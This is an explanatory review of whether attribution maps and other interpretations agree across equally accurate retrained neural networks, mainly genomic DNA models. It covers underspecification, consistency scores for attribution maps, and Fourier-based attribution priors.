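# Equal accuracy, different mechanisms: how far interpretations agree across retrained genomic and language models

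## Why equally accurate models can work differently

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs come close to the right answers on a collection of examples. Researchers then measure the network's held-out accuracy, which is its score on examples they kept out of training. The weights start at random values, and the training examples usually arrive in random order. One number, the seed, fixes these random choices. A retrained model has the same architecture (the layout of layers and connections) and training data as another model, but a different seed.

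Retrained models often score almost identically. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, and the copies labelled 75.9% of held-out images correctly, give or take 0.11 points. Any of the 50 could label more images of the same kind, but the choice matters more to someone who wants to know how the network arrives at its answers. Biologists examine networks trained on DNA to learn which stretches of sequence control genes, and AI researchers examine language models to learn how they compute what they write. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, trained 1,000 small networks on credit and income data, again changing only the seed, and found that networks with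 similar accuracy could give markedly different explanations for the same input.

### Networks that predict from DNA

DNA is a sequence made up of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. Neural networks take numbers as input, so researchers represent each position with four numbers, one per letter, using a 1 for the letter present and a 0 for the other three. This one-hot encoding turns a sequence of L letters into a table of L rows and four columns.

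The output is usually a prediction of a laboratory measurement, such as whether a particular protein binds to the sequence or how accessible the DNA is in a given cell type. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a large current model from Google DeepMind. AlphaGenome takes in 1 million letters and predicts 5,930 human "tracks", each giving the values of one measurement along the genome. Its developers tested it on regions of the genome not used in training. Many research models are far smaller, with an input of 200 letters and a single yes-or-no output.

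Cells switch genes on and off partly through proteins that attach to DNA at short patterns called motifs, each about 6 to 20 letters long. In *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*, Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues (2022) name discovering motifs and how they depend on one another as a major goal of interpreting genomic neural networks.

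Researchers can also combine several models. An ensemble averages the predictions or explanations of separately trained models. Distillation trains one model to reproduce the outputs of another model or of an ensemble. For example, Avsec and colleagues trained the version of AlphaGenome that scores mutations as a "student" on the outputs of "teacher" models.

### Attribution maps

An attribution map scores each position of an input by how much it contributed to one prediction. The method that requires the least computation is to take the gradient, which measures how fast the output would change if any one input number rose slightly. One backward pass through the network computes this for every input number. Researchers call the result a saliency map.

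In-silico mutagenesis replaces each letter of a sequence in turn with each of the other three, runs the network on every altered sequence and records how much the prediction changes. A sequence of 200 letters needs 600 extra runs. The result is a table with four rows and L columns, where L is the length of the sequence (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025, in *Deep Learning and Explainable AI*).

Gradients and single mutations can both overlook an input that matters. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, and then stays flat. When both inputs equal 1, the slope is zero, and setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1. Both methods therefore score each input at zero, although setting both inputs to 0 would lower the output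 to 0. The paper's method, DeepLIFT, compares the input with a chosen reference input and divides the whole difference in output among the input positions. With (0, 0) as the reference, each input receives 0.5. For DNA, the analyst can use shuffled copies of the original sequence as references and average the results.

DeepSHAP adapts DeepLIFT to approximate Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit, using a set of background samples. An input's Shapley value is the change in the output when that input is added to those already known, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added.

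A common way to compare two maps, or any two interpretations, is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two maps each have 10 important positions and share 5 of them, the index is 5/15, or 0.33. The index is hard to interpret without a random baseline, which is the agreement that two unrelated interpretations would show by chance. Two random sets of 10 positions out of 100 share one position on average, which corresponds to an index of about 0.05.

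### The parts of a language model

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Almost all current language models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of similar layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer takes this list as input and adds its output to it. Within a layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and each head learns its own pattern of which tokens to take information from. For example, one head may copy information from the previous token, and another from an earlier occurrence of the same word. Some DNA models, such as AlphaGenome, also contain transformer layers.

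A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that researchers say carries out a particular task. They typically test this by disabling everything outside the circuit and checking whether the model can still do the task.

Single units inside a network are often hard to interpret. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) cite a unit in an image network that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. Researchers try to get around this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small separate network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Each unit of the SAE is called a latent, and the concept researchers take it to represent is called a feature. An SAE starts from its own random weights, and two SAEs trained on the same language model with different seeds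 learn lists that only partly match.

### Two inputs that always agree

Accuracy does not determine how a model works, as a linear model with two inputs shows. If x₁ and x₂ both equal x in every example, in training and afterwards, and the right answer is also x, then a model with weights (w₁, w₂) outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + w₂)x. Any weights that sum to 1 give perfect predictions. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) predict identically, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. The gradients of a linear model are its weights, so a gradient attribution map gives all the credit to x₁ in the first model, all to x₂ in the second, and half to each in the third. Changing one input at a time produces the same disagreement, because it creates inputs that never occur in the data, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, on which the three models' outputs differ.

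The seed determines which of these models training produces. Ordinary gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, because the two inputs are always equal, so the difference between the weights stays the same throughout training. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) finishes at (0.7, 0.3), and one that starts at (0, 0) finishes at (0.5, 0.5). With a mild penalty on large weights, every run finishes very close to (0.5, 0.5). How much explanations vary between seeds therefore depends on the training recipe. Ley and colleagues deliberately left out such penalties because they might have narrowed the range of explanations, so their networks may disagree more than networks trained in the usual way.

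Each of the three maps is correct about its own model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, distinguish two versions of the Shapley value. The interventional version treats the inputs as if they could vary independently. For a linear model, it gives input i the score wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the input's average, so the three maps still disagree. The observational version keeps the dependence between the inputs, so knowing x₁ also determines x₂. Whichever input is added first therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each input half in all three models. The maps then agree, but they give half the credit to an input whose weight may be zero.

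The better version depends on the purpose. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, hypothetical loan applicants changed the features that an explanation ranked highest, and their predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. In another, the researchers used real measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational ranking recovered more of the 40. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reports that many other explanation methods face the same choice whenever inputs are correlated.

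The inputs in one-hot DNA are tied in this way because the four numbers at each position always sum to 1. If we add 5 to all four weights of a linear model at one position and subtract 5 from its constant term, its predictions on real sequences stay the same, but every gradient at that position rises by 5. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) describes the general case. A network can take any four numbers as input, but data exist only for combinations that represent a letter, so the network's behaviour on other inputs can be arbitrary and can add noise to the gradient. Mutagenesis avoids this problem because a mutated sequence is still a valid sequence. It is still affected by looser ties within the genome, where several positions may carry information about the same biological feature, as Wang and colleagues note.

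### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models with equivalent held-out accuracy. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. In their example from epidemiology, infections early in an epidemic grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, so a β of 0.3 with a D of 10 days fits as well as a β of 0.45 with a D of 4 days, since both give 0.2. Yet pairs that fit equally well can produce forecasts of the peak that differ by orders of magnitude.

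D'Amour and colleagues also found the tied-inputs problem in real genetic data. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait from many genetic variants, and neighbouring variants often occur together so regularly that a model can use one in place of another. They built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection of variants to represent the clusters of correlated variants. The scores performed about equally well on held-out British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database, but their performance varied much more on participants from other backgrounds. How well a score performed in the British group hardly predicted how well it performed in the other group (a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean identical rankings).

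They were mainly concerned with how models behave on new kinds of data. The existence of different, equally good solutions also affects explanations, but training may never reach a given solution, and only retraining can show whether it does.

### A ripple too small to affect accuracy

Explanations can also differ when no inputs are tied. The functions g(x) = x and f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differ by more than 0.01, and their average squared difference is about 0.00005, which is smaller than the noise in most measurements. But the slope of g is 1 everywhere, while the slope of f is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which ranges from −9 to 11 and can swing from one extreme to the other when x moves by about 0.003. A retrained model with the sine term shifted slightly would predict just as well but have different slopes at the same inputs.

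The ripple has little effect on methods that take large steps, since moving x from 0 to 1 changes f by between 0.99 and 1.01. Mutagenesis and DeepLIFT compare inputs some distance apart, so this kind of variation should affect them less than it affects plain gradients. They have no such advantage with tied inputs, because the models differ by large amounts once the tie breaks.

Research on benign overfitting suggests one reason why a network might acquire ripples. Overfitting means fitting the noise in the training data along with the pattern. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) examines when a model can fit noisy training data perfectly and still predict nearly as well as possible. In the linear models it studies, this requires many more directions in the space of weights than there are training examples, and most of these directions must hardly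 matter for prediction. The model can then fit the noise along those directions with little effect on its predictions.

*Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for data with a fixed number of input dimensions, overfitting can be benign only if the fitted function has large derivatives. The paper's successful models consist of a smooth signal plus narrow spikes that reach the noisy data points, much like f above. Very wide networks with the common ReLU activation, which passes positive values on and sets negative ones to zero, did not overfit benignly in this setting. Adding a tiny, fast wave to the activation made them do so. These results show that accurate functions can have large derivatives, but not that the networks biologists train have them.

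Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, proved that models which fit noisy training data exactly can reach the best possible rate of ordinary error and still fall well short of the best possible robustness to small input changes. An adversary can move a test input onto a nearby training point, where the model has memorised that point's noise. With more training data, more such points are within reach and the largest error among them grows, so additional data can make these models less robust. Robustness is linked to gradient maps because a large change in output over a short distance requires a steep slope somewhere between the two inputs.

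Majdandzic and colleagues apply the idea of benign overfitting to genomics, using the term more loosely for any case in which training and test performance diverge while test performance stays high. They suggest that it degrades attribution maps, which depend on the local shape of the learned function. In their tests, 327 accurate networks trained on synthetic DNA produced maps of very different quality.

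### What to rerun, and what the result can support

Analysts can test whether an interpretation is repeatable in several ways. Retraining the model from a new seed shows how much the finding depends on one training run. Rerunning the interpretation tool on the same model and data shows how much the finding depends on randomness in the tool, such as an SAE's starting weights or DeepLIFT's shuffled references. Running the tool on the same model with a new sample of sequences or texts measures sampling error. If a study changes all of these together, analysts cannot tell which change caused a disagreement.

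Freiesleben and colleagues separate model error, which arises because a trained model differs from the ideal predictor, from estimation error, which arises because the analyst examines the model on a limited sample. In their example, a network predicts pupils' mathematics grades, and most of the uncertainty about the link with grades in Portuguese came from model error, which error bars that treat the model as fixed would have left out.

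*Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (Golchian and Wright, 2025) gives a formula that accounts for variation between trained models. The analyst fits k models, interprets each one, and averages the results. The estimated variance of that average is (1/k + c) times the variance among the k interpretations. The term c is zero if every model gets fresh data. If the models share one dataset and each trains on a resampled part of it, a standard correction sets c to the size of the test set divided by the size of the training set. If that ratio is 0.25, the multiplier never falls below 0.25, however many models the analyst fits, because refitting adds no new data. Retraining on identical data with new seeds captures even less of the total uncertainty, since the training examples never change.

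How much repetition an interpretation needs depends on the claim it is meant to support. A claim about one model, such as why a particular language model gave a particular answer, requires a reliable tool and an adequate sample, but no retraining. Freiesleben and colleagues call this kind of study a model audit. A circuit may correctly describe one model even if no retrained model contains it. A claim about all models trained in a certain way requires retraining, because it concerns the average over many runs and the spread around it.

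Claims about the world need still more evidence. An interpretation's expected squared error, measured against the truth, is its squared bias plus its variance between fits, and agreement among retrained models is evidence only that the variance is small. In the tied-inputs example, if x₁ causes the outcome and x₂ only occurs alongside it, a penalty on large weights still leads every seed to (0.5, 0.5). The models agree perfectly, but a biologist who read their weights as causal effects would be wrong about both inputs.

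Freiesleben and colleagues add that an interpretation method can support conclusions about the world only if a small change in a model's predictions produces only a small change in the method's result. Gradients fail this test in the ripple example, where models with nearly equal predictions have slopes of 1 and 11. Interventional Shapley values fail it when inputs are tied, because they can differ between models whose predictions are exactly equal. Observational Shapley values pass in the tied case, but they recover an association in the data. Finding out which of the two inputs is the cause would take an experiment that separates them.

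## 327 accurate networks with different attribution maps

Attribution maps are hard to judge on real DNA because nobody knows exactly which letters matter. Majdandzic and colleagues avoided this problem by planting motifs at known positions in random DNA sequences. They trained hundreds of networks to recognise the motifs and measured how well each network's attribution maps picked out the planted letters. They then designed two scores meant to rank the networks in roughly the same order without using the known positions, so that biologists could apply the scores to real data.

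### A task with a known explanation

The dataset contains 20,000 sequences of 200 letters. Each letter is random, with A, C, G and T equally likely, except where the researchers planted a motif from JASPAR, a public database of motifs. A positive sequence contains 3 to 5 "core" motifs (up to 6, according to the paper's appendix). The core motifs are those of the proteins CTCF, SP1, YY1, GABPA and SRF, and the same one can appear more than once in a sequence. The motifs in a negative sequence come from a pool that includes 50 others. The researchers used 14,000 sequences for training, 2,000 to choose which stage of training to keep, and 4,000 for the final test.

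All the networks had four convolutional layers, which slide small pattern detectors along the sequence, but their training recipes differed. Half of the recipes used the ReLU activation in the first layer, and the rest used an exponential activation, which outputs eˣ and so amplifies strong matches far more than weak ones. Some recipes included batch normalisation, which rescales the activity within the network during training. Most also added a regularisation method, such as mixing random noise into the training sequences. The researchers trained networks with each of the 26 recipes from 15 random starts, for a total of 390.

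The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen positive sequence higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They kept the 327 of 390 networks with an AUROC of at least 0.97 (the appendix table accounts for 317 of them).

### Signal and noise in the maps

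For each of these networks, the researchers computed saliency maps for the positive sequences and then a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the average attribution score at the planted motif positions, and the noise is the average of the ten highest scores elsewhere in the sequence. If the motif letters average 0.6 and the ten highest background scores average 0.3, the ratio is 2. A ratio below 1 means the ten highest background scores average more than the motif letters do. The ratio excludes lower background scores because biologists look for motifs among the highest scores in a map, where a few high background scores can mislead them.

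The networks' test accuracy did not predict this ratio. The appendix gives averages for each recipe, and the five recipes below show how far the two measures can diverge.

| Training recipe | AUROC | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ReLU, no batch normalisation | 0.973 | 0.47 |
| No added regularisation, ReLU, no batch normalisation | 0.974 | 0.78 |
| No added regularisation, exponential, batch normalisation | 0.974 | 2.45 |
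| Input noise, ReLU, no batch normalisation | 0.982 | 0.94 |
| Input noise, exponential, batch normalisation | 0.981 | 2.98 |

The second and third recipes have the same accuracy to three decimal places, but one has about three times the signal-to-noise ratio of the other. Across all 26 recipes, average AUROC and average signal-to-noise ratio have a correlation of only 0.24. The first-layer activation made much more difference to the ratio. The 13 exponential recipes have a mean ratio of 2.10 and the 13 ReLU recipes a mean of 0.99, while both groups have a mean AUROC of 0.978. In *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, a review from the same laboratory, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) suggest that this is because strongly nonlinear activations amplify regulatory signals and suppress the background.

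Although the overall correlation was low, among the 13 ReLU recipes alone the more accurate ones tended to have cleaner maps, with a correlation of 0.71. For two of the ReLU recipes with the highest ratios, only 3 or 4 of the 15 random starts passed the accuracy cutoff, so their averages are based on very few networks. The cutoff also removed the 63 weakest networks and left the recipes' average accuracy between 0.973 and 0.983, so the results apply only to choosing among networks that are already good.

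The experiment also mixes two sources of variation, the training recipe and the seed. Recipes differ in activation, normalisation or regularisation, and the appendix averages over seeds, so the threefold gap in the table is a difference between recipes. The gap still shows underspecification, because held-out accuracy gives an analyst no reason to prefer one recipe to the other.

A map can describe its network accurately and still have a low signal-to-noise ratio. If a network responds to background letters, an accurate map will highlight them. The network may even be right to respond, because any particular six-letter pattern turns up by chance in about one random 200-letter sequence in 20. If that pattern resembles a core motif, the ratio still counts the network's response as noise. An accurate map can also give a planted motif little credit. A sequence with five core motifs is still positive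 after losing one, so a network's output may barely depend on any single motif. The ratio measures how closely a map matches the planted truth, which is what a biologist hoping to discover motifs wants to know.

Majdandzic and colleagues compare two networks with similarly high accuracy, Model 1 and Model 2. Model 1 has a much higher signal-to-noise ratio. When they plotted saliency maps of both networks for one test sequence using plain gradients, Model 1's peaks visibly matched the planted motifs, while Model 2's were much harder to relate to them. They reached similar conclusions with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the real one, and with SmoothGrad, which averages it over noisy copies of the input.

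### Counting six-letter patterns

Both consistency scores are based on the idea that a motif recurs in many sequences, whereas noise falls on different letters each time. If the high-scoring positions in a network's maps repeatedly form the same short patterns, the network has probably found motifs. The first score, the k-mer score, tests this by counting k-mers, which are patterns of k letters. The researchers set k to 6, which allows 4,096 different patterns.

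The calculation first marks the positions in each sequence whose attribution scores are in the top 10%, which is 20 positions in a 200-letter sequence. Each sequence has its own threshold because the overall size of the scores varies between sequences. Neighbouring marked positions form stretches, and the method extends each stretch by two letters at one end, since the weaker letters of a motif often fall just below the threshold. A stretch must then be at least six letters long to count, so four marked letters in a row are enough. The method counts every six-letter pattern inside these stretches, pools the counts over all the test sequences and converts them into frequencies, P. It does the same for all positions, marked or not, to get the reference frequencies, Q.

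The score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one set of frequencies departs from another:

KL(P, Q) = Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

The sum runs over all the patterns. Suppose there were only four, each making up a quarter of the reference. If one network's important positions contain them in the proportions 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, its score is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.25) + 3 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.25), or about 0.45. A network with proportions of 0.3, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2 scores about 0.01, because its important positions look almost like a random sample of the DNA.

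Certain six-letter patterns are much more common at Model 1's important positions than in the sequences as a whole, while the pattern frequencies at Model 2's important positions are less skewed.

### Clustering attribution vectors

The k-mer score uses attribution scores only to decide which positions to keep. The second score, k-attr-mean, uses the values themselves. A saliency map has four values at each position, one for each possible letter, which indicate which letters would raise the network's output and which would lower it.

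The method first corrects the four values at each position so that they sum to zero. It then averages the values over a window of three neighbouring positions, so each position also carries some information about its surroundings. Because the four values sum to zero, any three determine the fourth, and a change of coordinates turns them into a point in three-dimensional space. The point's distance from the centre reflects how strongly the network responds at that position. Its direction, which two angles can describe, reflects which letters the network favours.

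If a network has learned a motif, the same combination of values appears wherever the motif does, so the points cluster in a few directions. The method keeps the top 10% of positions in each sequence, as before, and sorts their directions into a grid of bins 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) wide. It weights each point according to its squared distance from the centre, although the paper describes the weight once as the squared distance and once as the inverse of the squared distance. Dividing the weight in each bin by the total weight gives a distribution, P.

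The reference Q is a blurred copy of P, made by averaging over a window 0.5 radians wide. Blurring breaks up tight clusters but keeps broad biases, such as the tendency of important motifs to have positive scores. The score is again the KL divergence between P and Q. In the extreme case where all the weight falls in one bin, the blur spreads it over a square of 25 bins, and the score is ln(1/0.04), or about 3.2. If the weight is already spread evenly, blurring changes nothing and the score is zero.

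Model 1's points form tighter clusters than Model 2's. The sequences in a cluster were often the same and matched all or part of a known motif. For Model 1, the clusters and the k-mer counts yielded similar motifs.

Neither calculation requires the locations of the motifs. The researchers had to choose several settings, including the pattern length, the 10% threshold and the width of the averaging window. Other choices led to largely the same conclusions about which networks were better, but changed how far apart the scores were. Majdandzic and colleagues suggest choosing settings that spread out the networks' scores on validation data. A wide spread makes networks easier to rank but does not guarantee the ranking is correct.

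### Whether the scores track the truth

A consistency score is useful only if it rises and falls with the signal-to-noise ratio. Majdandzic and colleagues plotted each score against the ratio and found a general trend with exceptions. They recommend the k-mer score for quickly discarding most of the poor networks, and k-attr-mean as the more sensitive measure. The paper reports no correlation coefficients, but the averages in its appendix give the following ones.

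| Correlation with the signal-to-noise ratio | AUROC | k-mer score | k-attr-mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 recipes | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| 13 ReLU recipes | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| 13 exponential recipes | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

The figure of 0.83 supports the authors' preference for k-attr-mean, but much of it comes from the difference between the two activations. Every exponential recipe has a higher k-attr-mean score than every ReLU recipe, and exponential recipes usually have cleaner maps. Among ReLU recipes alone, k-attr-mean is almost unrelated to map quality, and the simpler k-mer score tracks it much better. Among exponential recipes, k-attr-mean does better than the k-mer score. These figures are rough because each group has only 13 averages, but they suggest that an analyst comparing ReLU networks should not rely on k-attr-mean alone.

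Individual recipes show the same pattern. A ReLU recipe has the highest k-mer score, 1.34, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.57. An exponential recipe with a higher ratio, 2.79, has a k-mer score of only 0.68.

### Twenty-six models of chromatin accessibility

Majdandzic and colleagues then applied the scores to networks trained on real measurements. They reused 26 models that Toneyan, Tang and Koo had trained for *Evaluating deep learning for predicting epigenomic profiles* (2022). The models take in 2,048 letters of DNA and predict chromatin accessibility in 15 human cell lines. Chromatin accessibility is how open the DNA is to proteins at each point along the genome. The data come from ATAC-seq, in which an enzyme cuts accessible DNA and attaches short adapter sequences to the cut ends so that a sequencing machine can read the fragments. The number of reads covering a position, called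 its coverage, indicates how open the DNA is there.

Eight of the models are binary and predict only whether a region contains a significant peak in coverage. The other 18 are quantitative and predict the coverage itself. The designs include plain convolutional networks (CNNs) and versions of the published models Basenji, BPNet and Basset, as well as ResidualBind, which adds layers that combine information over longer distances.

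Toneyan and colleagues had already found that models with similar accuracy differed widely in how consistent their predictions were. They cut 20 overlapping windows from each test sequence and compared a model's predictions for the central 1,024 letters, which every window contained. A reliable model should make nearly the same prediction from each window. In another test, the researchers inserted two copies of a motif called AP-1 into random backgrounds. In quantitative models, two copies raised the prediction by more than the sum of their separate effects, as if the motifs cooperated. The researchers found no strong evidence of this in binary models. A biologist could therefore draw different conclusions about AP-1 from the two kinds of model, although the binary models were also less accurate overall.

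To compare consistency, Majdandzic and colleagues computed 3,968 saliency maps for each model, using sequences with high coverage in the GM12878 cell line. They measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and measured coverage along each test sequence, averaged over the sequences. The most accurate models did not have the most consistent maps.

| Model | Accuracy (correlation) | k-mer score | k-attr-mean score |
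|---|---|---|---|
| ResidualBind-32, quantitative, exponential | 0.686 | 0.087 | 0.257 |
| ResidualBind-base, quantitative, exponential | 0.670 | 0.103 | 0.304 |
| ResidualBind-base, quantitative, ReLU | 0.652 | 0.076 | 0.147 |
| CNN-base, quantitative, exponential | 0.605 | 0.142 | 0.494 |
| Basenji, binary, exponential | 0.557 | 0.203 | 0.613 |
| Basset, binary, exponential | 0.515 | 0.021 | 0.567 |

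The first model in the table is the most accurate of the 26, and binary Basenji has the highest score on both consistency measures. Across all 26, accuracy and k-attr-mean have a correlation of −0.49, so the better predictors tended to have less consistent maps. This need not mean that accuracy harms interpretation, because the ResidualBind models, which combine high accuracy with low consistency scores, account for much of the correlation. The trade-off largely disappears in the 12 pairs of models that differ only in their first-layer activation. The version with the exponential activation has the higher k-attr-mean score in all 12 pairs and the higher accuracy in 9.

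The exponential version of Basset ranks last of the 26 on the k-mer score but second on k-attr-mean. Because the data contain no planted motifs, it is impossible to tell from the scores alone which of the two is misleading.

Majdandzic and colleagues propose selecting models on both accuracy and consistency, but they don't specify how much accuracy to give up for consistency. An analyst could set a minimum accuracy and take the most consistent model that meets it. With a minimum of 0.65 on these data and consistency measured by k-attr-mean, this procedure selects ResidualBind-base, which has an accuracy of 0.670 and a consistency score of 0.304. Lowering the minimum to 0.60 selects CNN-base instead and raises the consistency score to 0.494. An analyst looking for motifs might accept the lower accuracy, though one who only needs predictions has no reason to.

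The evidence that higher scores mean better maps is weaker here than in the synthetic task. The researchers chose three models that were nearly equal in accuracy but differed in consistency, and compared their maps for two representative sequences by eye. The higher-scoring model showed known motifs more clearly. Such checks are common in the field. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers on interpretable machine learning in genomics. They found that 86% used a single interpretation method and nearly half relied on visual inspection. Most reported only one to three examples in which the interpretation matched known biology. Zhou and colleagues argue that a handful of good examples is weak evidence of a method's usual performance, and that researchers must evaluate predictive accuracy and explanation quality separately.

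### Consistent maps can be incomplete or wrong

The most serious limitation that Majdandzic and colleagues acknowledge is that a model that learns a few motifs well can outscore one that learns more of them. For the k-mer score, this follows from the formula. Suppose two of the four equally common patterns in the earlier example are real motifs. A network whose important positions always contain the first motif scores ln 4, or 1.39. A network that finds both equally often scores ln 2, or 0.69, although it has learned twice as many motifs. In general, if every motif contributes the same number of patterns and there is no noise, a network that finds n motifs scores ln n less than a network that finds one. For the five core motifs of the synthetic task, that difference would be 1.61, which is more than the whole range of k-mer scores across the 26 recipes (0.10 to 1.34).

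In principle, k-attr-mean is less exposed to this problem because its reference is a blurred copy of the same distribution. Two clusters that are far apart, each with half the weight, score about 3.2, the same as a single cluster. This protection fails when the clusters are close enough for the blur to merge them. The grid fits only about 80 separate windows of 0.5 by 0.5 radians, and a single motif may fill several because its parts point in different directions. Majdandzic and colleagues expect such crowding to make their scores less sensitive as the number of prediction tasks grows. They also note that a motif's importance can depend on its neighbours. A network that has correctly learned this will give the motif different scores in different sequences and may look inconsistent.

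They suggest adding a measure of how many different patterns a model finds. Sarkar, Tang and colleagues use a similar measure in *Designing DNA With Tunable Regulatory Activity Using Discrete Diffusion* to evaluate artificial regulatory DNA that they generate. They score all the sequences with the same fixed prediction model, so differences in the consistency score come from the sequences and not the network. Alongside k-attr-mean, calculated with a window of six letters on 2,000 sequences, they measure how much the attribution maps of the generated sequences differ from one another. A generator that repeated one arrangement of motifs could score well on k-attr-mean but would score badly on this second measure.

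A network can also be consistently wrong. Regulatory regions often have an unusual mix of letters, which a network may use as a shortcut instead of recognising motifs. Zhou and colleagues tested five attribution methods on networks trained to predict the binding of five proteins, and checked the maps against experimentally supported binding sites. For CTCF, which has a long, distinctive motif, the highest-scoring stretch typically overlapped more than half of the true site in the model they describe most fully. For SP1, which binds in regions rich in G and C, the overlap was close to zero in most sequences. Zhou and colleagues suspect the maps reflected the general composition of the DNA.

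SP1 is also one of the five core motifs in the synthetic task, but the background there contains all four letters in equal proportions, so this shortcut is much less useful. On real data, the attribution maps of a network that relied on it would highlight GC-rich patterns in many sequences. Those patterns would be more common at the positions marked important than elsewhere, so the network's k-mer score could be high.

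One way to detect such errors is to add known effects to real data. Reynolds and Pan (2025) did this in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, using networks that predict height from the genetic variants of about 300,000 people. They added synthetic variants with specified effects and checked how many each attribution method recovered. The consistency scores cannot replace this kind of test, but they take much less work, since they need only a trained network and its attribution maps.

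Both scores compare a single network's maps with one another across many sequences, so they do not measure whether different networks agree. Two networks could both score highly even if one relied mainly on CTCF motifs and the other mainly on SP1 motifs, and a biologist who examined only one of them would have no sign of the difference. To find such disagreements, researchers have to compare the networks' maps for the same sequences.

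## Protein-binding models retrained from thirty random starts

In *Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models*, Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020) trained networks on real data about where proteins bind to DNA. They used up to 30 random starts and measured how well the networks' attribution maps agreed on the same sequences. They then repeated the training with an added penalty on maps too jagged to come from motifs. The maps from the penalised networks agreed more with one another, although the networks' accuracy hardly changed.

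Networks that use other biological data also show this kind of disagreement. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, a 2025 paper on networks that combine several types of molecular measurement, reports that molecules ranked among the most important in one run can fall below the median in another run with different starting weights.

### Four datasets and two kinds of model

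Three of the four datasets come from ChIP-seq, an experiment that extracts the DNA attached to a chosen protein and sequences it. One covers the protein SPI1 in four cell types, another covers GATA2 in three, and the third covers Nanog, Oct4 and Sox2 in mouse embryonic stem cells. The fourth comes from DNase-seq, which uses an enzyme that cuts accessible DNA, and measures chromatin accessibility in K562, a line of leukaemia cells.

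Tseng and colleagues trained two kinds of model on each dataset. Binary models take in 1,000 letters and predict whether a significant peak in the measurement overlaps the centre. Profile models take in 1,346 letters and predict the measurement at every position. The shape of a profile contains information about where the motif lies, whereas a binary model learns from one yes-or-no label per sequence and overfits more easily. Nagai and colleagues report that the field has since shifted from binary labels to profiles, so the profile results are closer to current practice.

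### A penalty on jagged maps

An attribution prior is a term in the training loss that depends on the network's attribution map. In an early example, *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) used expert annotations to decide which input gradients to penalise. Nobody can annotate the irrelevant letters of a whole genome, so Tseng and colleagues relied on the weaker knowledge that motifs are rarely shorter than 6 or 7 letters. A high score on one letter with low scores on either side is therefore probably noise.

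The training loss has two parts:

loss = error(f(x), y) + λ · penalty(g(x, f))

Here x is the DNA sequence, y the correct answer, f the network and g the attribution map. The researchers based g on gradients, which take little compute, because training has to recompute the map at every step.

To compute the penalty, they take the absolute size of the gradient at each position and smooth the resulting list slightly. A Fourier transform then rewrites the list as a sum of waves. In a sequence of 1,000 letters, wave i completes i cycles, so it repeats every 1000/i letters. Its magnitude mᵢ measures how strongly that wave contributes to the map. Dividing each magnitude by the sum of them all gives m̂ᵢ, the wave's share of the total. Because only shares count, a network cannot reduce the penalty by shrinking all its gradients equally. The penalty is

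penalty = 1 − Σ wᵢ m̂ᵢ

where wᵢ = 1 if i ≤ T, and wᵢ = 1 / (1 + (i − T)ˢ) if i > T.

The threshold T is the fastest wave that incurs no penalty. For a minimum motif length of 7 letters, T is about 1000/7, or 143. Above T the weights fall, and a larger exponent s makes the cut-off sharper. Tseng and colleagues set s to 0.2, so the weight drops from 1 to 0.5 just above T, then declines slowly to 0.28 a hundred waves later and 0.24 at the fastest wave.

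The multiplier λ weights the penalty relative to prediction error. It was 1 for binary models. For profile models, it was half the prediction loss of a model trained without the penalty, which kept the two parts of the loss on a similar scale.

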